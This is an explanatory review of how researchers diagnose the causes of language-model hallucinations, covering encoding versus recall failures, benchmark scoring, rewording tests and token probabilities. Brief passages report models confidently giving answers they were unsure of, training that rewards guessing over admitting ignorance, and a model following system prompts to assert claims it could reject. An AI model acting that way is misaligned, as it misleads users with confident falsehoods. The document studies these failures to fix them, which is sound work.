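# Diagnosing the Causes of Hallucination in Language Models

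## What is a hallucination, and what counts as its cause?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These chatbots answer many questions correctly, but they also sometimes state falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, as fluently and confidently as everything else they write. Diagnosing a hallucination means making a claim about its cause that is specific enough to predict which changes would remove the error and which would not.

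In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Several different faults could have produced those dates. DeepSeek-V3's training text may never have mentioned the birthday, or may have mentioned it once and left no usable trace. The model would then not contain the fact, which is called an encoding failure. Or the model may contain the fact but fail to produce it when asked for only a day and month, which would be a recall failure. In a chatbot with web search, the search might have found nothing, or a page about a different Adam Kalai. A later stage of training might have taught the model to give a date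 where it would otherwise have declined. With most test questions, the answer key could also be wrong, although Kalai is presumably a reliable source for his own birthday.

The user sees a wrong date in every case, but the remedies have little in common. Rewording the question might fix a recall failure, but it won't help if the model never learned the date.

### How a language model arrives at a birthday

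*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole text follows from the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$P(\text{whole text}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) \times P(\text{third} \mid \text{first two}) \times \cdots$$

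To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, more or less at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. If the probability is spread over many dates, one run may pick "03" and another "15", so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Early tokens also constrain later ones. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) uses the common term "snowballing" for a response in which one poor token leads to more errors, because the tokens after it continue the sentence fluently rather than truthfully. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens with its own probability, and the sampling procedure doesn't reserve it for cases where the model lacks the answer.

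A neural network computes the probabilities. Its parameters are billions of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every user and every question. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the parameters while processing a particular text, so they differ from question to question. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of two alternating kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, so at the position where the date should begin, it can use the earlier tokens "Kalai" and "birthday". A feed-forward layer then transforms the numbers at each position separately. An encoding failure means that the parameters do not hold the date, so it can reach the activations only through the prompt, the text that the model receives. In a recall failure, the parameters hold the date, but the wording of the prompt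 produces activations that do not lead to it.

Training happens in stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. Brunello puts the training text of common small open models at 2 to 15 trillion tokens. All of Wikipedia is about 6 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the smallest of these collections, and much of the rest comes from the open web. Developers filter this material, but the training objective has no term for truth. The network is trained to predict a forum post with the wrong birthday just as it is trained to predict an encyclopedia entry with the right one. Pretraining produces the base model.

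Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a long chain of thought before they reply, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If the grader gives one point for a correct date and none for either a wrong date or "I don't know", guessing can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

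Many products add retrieval, which fetches documents and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from. Brunello distinguishes three parts of such a system: the user's query, the retrieved context, and the response. An error can begin in any of them.

### Which errors count

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact without signalling doubt. Researchers most often drop the last condition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, and 4 reported having done so in their own work.

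The narrower definition is practical because readers know to check an answer like "I'm not sure, but perhaps 3 July", but get no such warning from "3 July" alone. Kim and colleagues therefore call a response confident if it contains no explicit sign of uncertainty, regardless of what is happening inside the network. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was in fact unsure of. Such an answer is a hallucination if it is false, and it might be possible to fix it without adding any knowledge, by getting the model to express the uncertainty it already has.

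"Unsupported" covers statements that nobody can check. One of Brunello's examples is a response that says unicorns are documented to have lived on the plains of Atlantis around 10,000 BC.

Whether a response counts as false also depends on what it is compared with. Brunello describes a system that is given a document listing the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 feet) and, when asked how tall the tower is, answers 1,083 metres. The answer is false about the world and contradicts the supplied text. Because the correct height was in the prompt, the search for a cause can start with how the model processed the document, not whether it had learned the height. Researchers call agreement with the world factuality and agreement with the supplied text faithfulness. A model that repeats a wrong height from the document is faithful but not factual, and the error comes from the document. If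 the model instead adds a correct fact that the document does not contain, the response is true but fails a strict test of faithfulness.

The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination cause confusion because papers define the second one differently. Both Brunello's survey and the paper by Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the model's input. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although there is only one. Brunello calls a statement extrinsic if it cannot be confirmed from the supplied text, whether or not it is true, while Kalai and colleagues use the term for a statement that contradicts the training data or external reality. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

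"Confabulation" is used even less consistently. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist however the question is reworded, and call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". Kalai's three birthdays are confabulations in the first sense, but nobody has reported the tests needed to tell whether they are also confabulations in the second. A model that gave 3 July every time, under every wording, would be confabulating only in the second sense. A claim that a method "detects confabulations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sense is meant.

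### What makes something a cause

A factor is a cause of an error if changing that factor, with everything else held fixed, would change the error. Philosophers call this the interventionist view of causation, and they call the deliberate change an intervention. The view suits language models unusually well because an engineer, unlike a doctor treating a patient, can rerun the same model on the same prompt with only one thing changed.

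One complication is that a model's answers can vary by chance. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates with nothing changed, so a different answer after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention had an effect. Researchers have to compare how often the error occurs with and without the intervention, or turn off the randomness in sampling.

The second is that some interventions correct the error whatever its cause. If the prompt includes Kalai's birthday, almost any model will copy it out, whether its parameters lacked the date or held it and failed to produce it, so the correction doesn't show which was the cause. Rewording the question without adding information is more informative, because it should help only when the model already holds the fact. Researchers often skip this step. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of 91 papers concluded that models needed external knowledge,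 and most of those had never checked whether a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting would have been enough.

A useful diagnosis therefore commits itself in both directions. For a wrong birthday, the main candidates make roughly these predictions:

| Suspected fault | A change that should help | A change that should not |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters do not hold the date | Supplying the date in the prompt, or training on it | Rewording the question |
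| The parameters hold the date, but the question does not bring it out | Some rewording that adds no information | Correcting the answer key |
| The search returned the wrong page | Supplying the right page | Rewording the question while the wrong page stays in the prompt |
| Training rewarded guesses | Training that gives credit for "I don't know" (the guess disappears; the right date need not appear) | Drawing more samples from the same model |
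| The answer key is wrong | Correcting the key | Any change to the model |

More than one row can be true of the same error, because each can explain a different aspect of it. DeepSeek-V3 possibly gave 3 July instead of the true date because its training text hardly mentioned the true date. Later training and the way graders score answers more likely explain why it gave a date at all when the prompt invited it to say "I don't know". Sampling explains why it gave 3 July on one attempt and 15 June on another. Supplying the missing fact would have prevented the error, and so would a stronger habit of declining. Kalai and colleagues divide their own account similarly. They derive a tendency to err from the statistics of pretraining, and they use the later stages to explain why the errors come out as confident guesses instead of admissions of ignorance.

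*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) has the same two-part structure. In its account, gaps in the data and limits on what any model can learn set a baseline error rate, which is then amplified by grading that gives no credit for expressing uncertainty. If this is right, it makes no sense to ask whether the data or the training caused a particular wrong birthday, just as it makes no sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

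Surveys sort the causes of hallucination by where they enter the system. Brunello reports one scheme with model-level causes such as missing or outdated knowledge, retrieval-level causes such as a distracting document, and inference-level causes such as snowballing. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort causes into data, training and inference, and say that these categories overlap. For example, incomplete training data can combine with an unstable sampling method to cause an error that neither would cause alone. Such lists are useful as reminders of where to look, but weaker as evidence about which causes are common. Lamba and colleagues based theirs on 30 studies, after excluding 58 others whose full text they could not get.

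Their survey also shows how easily a list of possible causes can be mistaken for an explanation. It cites a case in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, received incomplete clinical prompts and produced fluent, fabricated prescriptions. It attributes this to gaps in the data, mismatched training, or some other effect at inference. All three are plausible, but they call for different repairs, and the example gives no evidence for one over the others.

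A prompt can cause a false statement even when the model has the right answer available. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that ask it to assert things it has the information to reject, at least where the likely harm is low. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the model didn't know the fact. Teaching it the fact again would be wasted effort, but deleting the instruction would probably solve the problem.

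"The model hallucinated" describes a symptom, which is that the model confidently stated something false or unsupported. It doesn't identify which change would have prevented that statement.

### Detecting an error, diagnosing it, and explaining a rate

A detector estimates whether a response is false, and it can do this well without identifying the cause. Suppose a detector samples several answers to the same question and flags them when they disagree. It would flag a model's answers about Kalai's birthday, but the dates would vary in much the same way whether the model had never learned the birthday or had learned it and could recall it only under some other wording. The detector would also miss a falsehood that the model repeats consistently, such as a misconception that is common in its training text.

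Some detectors may not be finding hallucinations in the strict sense. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent hallucination methods on two language models and found that the detection methods flagged confident errors less often than responses that expressed uncertainty, which already gives the reader a warning.

A diagnosis can also address a single error or an error rate, and the two need different evidence. Error rates are still substantial. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, answering 79% of questions correctly at the highest effort setting. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or gave partial answers on the remaining 9% or so.

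The benchmark's own "hallucination rate" uses a different denominator. It divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Fable 5.2's rate is a little over half (about 12 in 21), while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate of any model, 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third lowest at 8%, although its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model can do well on this measure without knowing much, as long as it declines to answer when it does not know.

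That makes changes in the rate easy to misread. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, the highest accuracy the firm had measured, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. These figures come from an earlier version of the test and are not comparable with current ones. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model attempted more questions, and wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24% of all questions. The gains and losses cancelled out in the net score. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer without documents and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

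By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 92% to 51% with only a modest gain in accuracy. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from refusals or partial answers replacing complete but wrong answers, rather than from greater knowledge.

The choice of questions affects the measured hallucination rate as much as the denominator does. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and warns that error rates on these should be far above those in ordinary use. In an earlier test on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, OpenAI found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5, its 2025 model, and in 22.0% of those from the older o3. Error rates on a benchmark of hard questions cannot be expected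 to match those in ordinary use, and neither is a model's "true" hallucination rate.

An explanation of a model's error rate is not an explanation of each error. Fable 5.1 declines to answer less often than Fable 5, which largely explains why it gave more wrong answers in total. But Fable 5 may have gotten some of the same questions wrong, and the newer model's greater readiness to answer doesn't explain those errors. Lowering the rate without knowing what caused the individual errors can also do harm. A developer who saw many wrong birthdays could train the model to decline such questions, and the rate would fall. If the parameters lacked the dates, that is about the best outcome possible without new information. If they held some of the dates, the model would now withhold answers that a better-phrased question could have drawn out, even though the lower rate would look like progress.

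## Did the model lack the fact, or fail to recall it?

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect the parameters of their best models, so most people diagnosing a wrong answer can only ask the model more questions. A correct answer to a reworded question suggests that the model had failed to recall the fact, while repeated wrong answers suggest that it never encoded the fact. Either inference can be wrong, and the published figures depend heavily on how many wordings researchers try and how many must produce a correct answer.

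### Errors with and without the knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each question once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and five times with some randomness. They counted a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared and as known if it appeared all six times, and excluded the rest. Researchers who study fine-tuning sort facts in a similar way before training models on them.

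The team then tried to provoke errors on the known facts. The harshest prompt put three questions with wrong answers before the real question and produced errors on 11 to 24% of known facts. The mildest asked for factual, precise answers and gave one worked example, yet it produced errors on 4 to 12%. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the neutral prompt, but named the Arctic fox when told to be factual.

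To test whether the same fix works for both kinds of error, the team added a sentence asking for entirely factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9 to 51% of errors on known facts, depending on the model and the prompt, but only about 1 to 3% of errors on unknown ones.

Part of that gap comes from how the team sorted the questions. A model that has given the right answer six times in a row is likely to return to it after almost any change of prompt. In the mildest setting, the sentence that fixed the errors was also nearly the same as the one that had provoked them, so its content is very unlikely to explain the correction. The errors on known facts are clearly unstable, which is consistent with the model storing the fact but recalling it only with some prompts. The evidence about the "unknown" facts is weaker, because six failures in one format don't show that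 the model would also have failed if the question had been asked differently.

### Profiling a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it by asking about each fact in several ways, one of which makes recall as easy as possible. An empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it can't recall. One example is the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question follows the order of the source text and asks where Oasis first played, while a reverse question asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

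The model answers every question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The grade of a question $q$ is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly correct or incorrect:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

Three correct answers, one incorrect one and four that the grader can't settle give a grade of 0.75. A question passes if its grade is above 0.5.

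Two tasks test whether the model encodes the fact, and it only needs to pass one. In the first, which closely resembles pretraining, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the club's name should appear and has to continue it. The second uses the same text but ends with a question, because chatbots are better at answering questions than at continuing articles.

To count as knowing the fact, the model has to pass four questions without the article: two direct and two reverse, each pair in a formal and a more conversational wording. Writing $E_f$ for the two encoding tasks and $Q_f$ for the four questions about a fact $f$, the definitions are:

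$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

Calderon and colleagues ask the four questions with and without "thinking", the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. They turn thinking off for the encoding tasks because the model might otherwise work out a fact it hadn't stored.

Suppose a model completes the Oasis article correctly in 7 of 8 attempts. Its grade is 0.875, so it encodes the fact. Without the article, it answers each question 8 times. It names the club 6 times for one direct question and 7 for the other, but names Oasis only once for one reverse question and twice for the other. It therefore doesn't know the fact without thinking. If it passes all four questions with thinking, its profile is "recall with thinking"; otherwise, it is "recall failure". A model that failed both article tasks and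 the four questions would have an encoding failure. A model that failed both article tasks might still pass the questions by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues call this inference without encoding.

The table gives the share of facts with each profile for two leading models of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and for a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B.

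| Profile | Encoded? | Passes all four questions? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

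These figures come from WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four questions, and a multiple-choice version of each of the four. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and used web search to find questions with more than one defensible answer, which the team then dropped. Thirteen models produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the responses, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160.

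Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 34%. Even with thinking, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures by about seven to one in Gemini 3 Pro and three to one in GPT-5. Small models more often lacked the fact. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32% because the larger model had encoded many more facts that it could fail to recall.

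### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question independently, with or without the article, $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts would count as encoded and only $0.9^4 = 66\%$ as known. Calderon and colleagues found about the same gap in the frontier models, even though this hypothetical model has no special difficulty with recall.

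Real results for the same fact are correlated, so the calculation exaggerates the effect. But it does show that a "recall failure" can be mild, such as passing three questions and failing the fourth. The larger models failed in both directions on only 15 to 30% of the facts they didn't know without thinking. Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern with thresholds as high as 0.99, but even with a stricter threshold, a fact must pass a harder test to count as known than to count as encoded.

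The same problem affects their result on rare facts. They compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a 5-point difference. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a 21-point difference. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. That may be right, but the encoding test requires only one success out of two, which shrinks a difference between groups, while the recall test requires four out of four, which magnifies it.

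The results on reverse questions are more convincing, because the same rule applies to direct and reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and many have blamed it on one-way learning, in which a model trained on "A is B" can get from A to B but not back. In multiple-choice form, though, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the thirteen models, and for nine they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the link in both directions. That inference doesn't quite follow, because a model that sees Oasis among four options can start from Oasis and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk. In either case, the model has the fact but failed to recall it when asked in reverse.

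In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without it, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If thinking only gave a model more chances to guess, whether it had encoded the fact should matter less. Guessing also can't explain why these models gave the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. Thinking helped most where recall had been worst. For GPT-5, it cut the difference between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

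Calderon and colleagues can't fully rule out that the models derived the answers from related facts. A model that lacks one fact about Oasis may also lack the facts needed to derive it, so derivation would also work better for encoded facts. The result doesn't hold for every model. The Gemma 3 models had no special training in thinking and received only a prompt to reason step by step. With that prompt, they answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer reliably, which looks more like varied guessing than better recall.

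### Rewording one question thirty ways

Profiling needs a source text, and there often isn't one for a wrong answer in a chat log. The re-elicitation test of Kim and colleagues needs only the question and its correct answer. They reworded each question 30 times without adding hints, and combined each version with three instructions, such as to output only the answer, and five decoding settings. That makes 450 conditions. If the model got the original question wrong, its label depends on what happened across all the conditions $c$:

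$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \text{correct}(c)\\
\text{Expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \neg\,\text{correct}(c),\ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \text{uncertain}(c)\\
\text{Confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \neg\,\text{correct}(c)\ \text{ and }\ \neg\,\text{uncertain}(c)
\end{aligned}$$

A semantic illusion corresponds to a recall failure. An encoding failure should appear as a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues claim only that a model that confabulates either lacks the fact or cannot access it.

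They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of short factual questions. With ten rewordings, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and 2% drew an expression of uncertainty. So in most cases some condition produced the right answer, but usually few did. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered about five of thirty rewordings correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%).

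Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the wrongly answered questions, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. These figures may overstate the improvement, because a single "I don't know" under any condition is enough to change the label. The models may still have answered wrongly, without expressing uncertainty, most of the time.

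A rewording could also have given the answer away. To check, the team compared the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after the new wording and the original. The average difference was close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the successes don't seem to come from hints.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Calderon and colleagues, who found no effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, because the two teams measured different things. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success on formally and conversationally worded questions. If the formal wording works for some facts and the conversational wording for others, the totals can match even though success on many individual facts depends on wording. Rewording the question is therefore still worth trying when explaining a particular error.

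#### Do the labels predict what will fix an error?

In their re-evaluation of 14 hallucination methods, Kim and colleagues gave each method only the original question. Methods based on uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of semantic illusions and 3.9% of confabulations. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. That rate is low, since outside knowledge ought to be the right remedy, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often didn't include the missing fact.

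The detection results were less clear. Under the ordinary instructions, the uncertainty-based detectors missed on average 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. When the models could answer "I don't know", the detectors missed 50% of the few remaining confabulations and still missed 36% of semantic illusions. These averages are a poor guide to any one method, because the methods varied widely, with standard deviations of about 25 to 34 percentage points.

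Kim and colleagues define one group of errors as those that rewording fixes, then report that these errors are easier to fix, which may seem circular. They reply that the methods never saw the rewordings, and that the gap also appears in methods that don't reword anything. This answers the charge of circularity but not a broader objection. A question with four successes in thirty is already closer to a correct answer than one with none, so almost any change is more likely to fix it. The labels could therefore predict which errors are easy to fix even if some of the successes were guesses.

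### Can a guess pass for knowledge?

Take Adam Kalai's birthday again. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 has no information about it and picks one of 365 dates at random each time. The chance of at least one correct answer in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - \left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^n$$

The chance of guessing a birthday correctly at least once is 3% in ten independent attempts, 8% in thirty, and 71% in 450. If one success is enough to count as a recall failure, a test using all 450 conditions would probably misclassify a model that knows nothing about the birthday. The true risk is lower because real attempts aren't independent, and models tend to repeat their favourite wrong answers. But many questions have far fewer plausible answers than a birthday. If each guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 40% of the time. The median success rates of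 13% and 17% are about what a model would achieve by guessing among six to eight candidates.

Trying more conditions makes this worse, because an extra condition can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of reach. They recommend about ten rewordings, because the resulting labels agree well with those from the full thirty (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). That supports using ten, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, since the same guesses could be mislabeled as knowledge in both cases.

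A majority threshold like WikiProfile's removes most lucky guesses, but not consistent ones. If a model always assumes that a Manchester band started out at the Boardwalk, it will be right about Oasis eight times out of eight without having stored where Oasis first played. Consistent guesses are a bigger problem for the encoding tasks than for ordinary questions, because the article supplies clues. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that the preceding text doesn't give away, but they relied on a language model to judge that.

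A better check would be to run the same rewordings on questions whose answers the model cannot have learned. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a set of 3,000 questions, some of them about events after the models' training data ends. These questions have true answers, so the share the model gets right under at least one rewording would estimate how often a lucky guess is counted as a "recall failure". The set's questions about invented people and things wouldn't work, because they have no right answer. Its questions about obscure facts wouldn't work either, because the model may have learned those facts, which Şenol and colleagues describe as hard to access rather than certainly unknown. Kim and colleagues excluded questions about later events from their semantic illusions, which was reasonable for their purpose but leaves their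 figures without this baseline.

The results depend on the choice of facts as much as on the scoring. Wikipedia, including the least-viewed fifth of its pages, is a standard ingredient of training data, and other websites copy and paraphrase it. The finding that frontier models encode 95 to 98% of facts from Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence about whether they encode a researcher's birthday or a small company's refund policy. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other kinds of text. When a model makes an error about a fact that appeared once on a personal web page, the best first guess is still that it never encoded the fact.

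### When the right answer loses to another token

Rewording the question is an indirect way to find out how close a model came to the right answer. Researchers can instead look up the probabilities of the model's output tokens, which are available for open models but not for many commercial ones.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. At the point where a model began its answer, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer. If the total was at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong, they called the error a commitment failure.

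In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin it have a combined probability of 0.501, divided among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131), "St" (0.115) and a small remainder. The wrong answer begins with "Mos", which has a probability of 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so it picks "Mos", even though the tokens that could begin the right answer are more probable in total.

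Commitment failures made up 16% of hallucinations in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. They also rose in number, from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest, even though total errors fell from 2,559 to 1,659.

Only about a fifth of these cases resemble the cathedral example. In the rest, the model chose a first token that fits the right answer but then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" covers every Adam the model might have named, so a high value is poor evidence that it had the answer "Adam Smith" available. Yeom and colleagues also graded answers by matching them against a list of accepted forms, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would count as a hallucination. Such an answer would often start with the right token, so it could easily be counted in this group.

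The figure is much lower if we count only the cases in which the model chose a wrong first token, ranging from 3% of hallucinations in the smallest models to 10% in Llama-3.1-70B. In these cases, it is more likely that the model had the correct answer available but did not give it, though a token like "C" can also begin many different answers.

Yeom and colleagues attribute these failures to instruction tuning, which concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens. Consistent with this, when the first token was wrong, its average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of every size. Their comparison within Qwen3.5-9B is less informative. The most probable token of the right answer averaged 0.26 in these failures and 0.78 in comparable correct answers, but some gap is unavoidable because a token that is less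 probable than another must have a probability below 0.5.

### When the facts are there but the reasoning fails

A model can also recall all the relevant facts and combine them badly. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare (2025)* covers 11 models and seven kinds of medical task. Physicians who audited the remaining errors attributed 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to gaps in knowledge.

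Two other results from the same study seem consistent with this. Asking the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. If missing medical knowledge were the main problem, one might expect the specialised models to do better.

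Neither result is conclusive. WikiProfile shows that thinking helps models recall single facts that need no reasoning, so an improvement from step-by-step prompting could come from better recall. The general-purpose and medical models also differ in much more than their exposure to medical text.

The audit relies on physicians to judge a cause from a finished response. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, a separate study, also used this kind of judgement. Two physicians assigned each error to one of five categories, including knowledge deficiency, ignoring key clues and inadequate diagnostic reasoning, and discussed the cases they disagreed on. Their agreement shows that they applied the categories in the same way, but it can't show whether a model that ignored an abnormal blood test had overlooked the result or had never learned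 what it meant.

Putting the relevant medical fact in the prompt could help distinguish a missing fact from a failure to recall it. If the model still makes the same mistake, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole cause. Without that test, the figure of 64 to 72% is an informed opinion about causes. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, also advises caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset.

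### Which repair each verdict suggests

When a model has failed to encode a fact, it needs to be given that fact, and if nobody can supply it, the model should decline to answer. If a developer finds encoding failures across a whole subject, Calderon and colleagues suggest more training data or a larger model.

Fixing a recall failure means changing how the model uses the knowledge it already has. Thinking is the easiest option to try, but leaving it on for every question takes a lot of compute. GPT-5 needed it for about a fifth of the WikiProfile facts and could recall most of the others without it, but a model can't reliably predict which questions will need it. Later training may improve direct recall. Calderon and colleagues also mention adding question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining text, so that each fact appears in more than one form.

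The cathedral error could be fixed by changing how the decoder chooses an answer. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's alternative beginnings would have favored the right answer, 0.501 to 0.312, though this requires first identifying which tokens belong to the same answer. For a reasoning error, more medical text is unlikely to help much, and it makes more sense to have the model work through the case step by step and then check the steps.

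A team that can always supply a reliable document may not need to tell encoding failures from recall failures. The distinction matters more when the model has to answer from memory, or when fetching documents is slow or expensive. A full WikiProfile run on a frontier model costs about $500, but trying ten rewordings of a single question is quick and costs very little. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this before adding outside knowledge. One right answer in ten attempts may be a guess, but if there are seven, the original wording is a much more likely cause of the failure than the training data.

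## Does the error come from the prompt, the surrounding system or the test?

If a model answers some rewordings of a question correctly but not the original, the next step is to find out which words made the difference. The error can also come from things the user never sees, such as the documents a search fetched or the software that runs the model. In an evaluation, the answer key or the grader can be wrong too. Engineers can change any of these, one at a time, without changing the model's parameters.

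### Which words trigger the false answer?

The simplest method is prompt ablation, which means deleting or replacing one part of the prompt and running the model again. If the error disappears, that part helped to cause it. The cause is harder to find when the trigger is several words scattered across the prompt. Deleting any one of them may change nothing, and a 20-token prompt has more than a million possible combinations of tokens to delete.

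Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, built a method for finding such combinations. They use the term "subsequence" for a set of tokens that keep their original order but need not be adjacent. In their account, a model hallucinates when associations that are "more frequent but non-factual" outweigh the true ones. One of their prompts describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model wrote "Elton John", who is English. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, even though this detail, if anything, counts against him. The reason is presumably that he wrote songs for the film.

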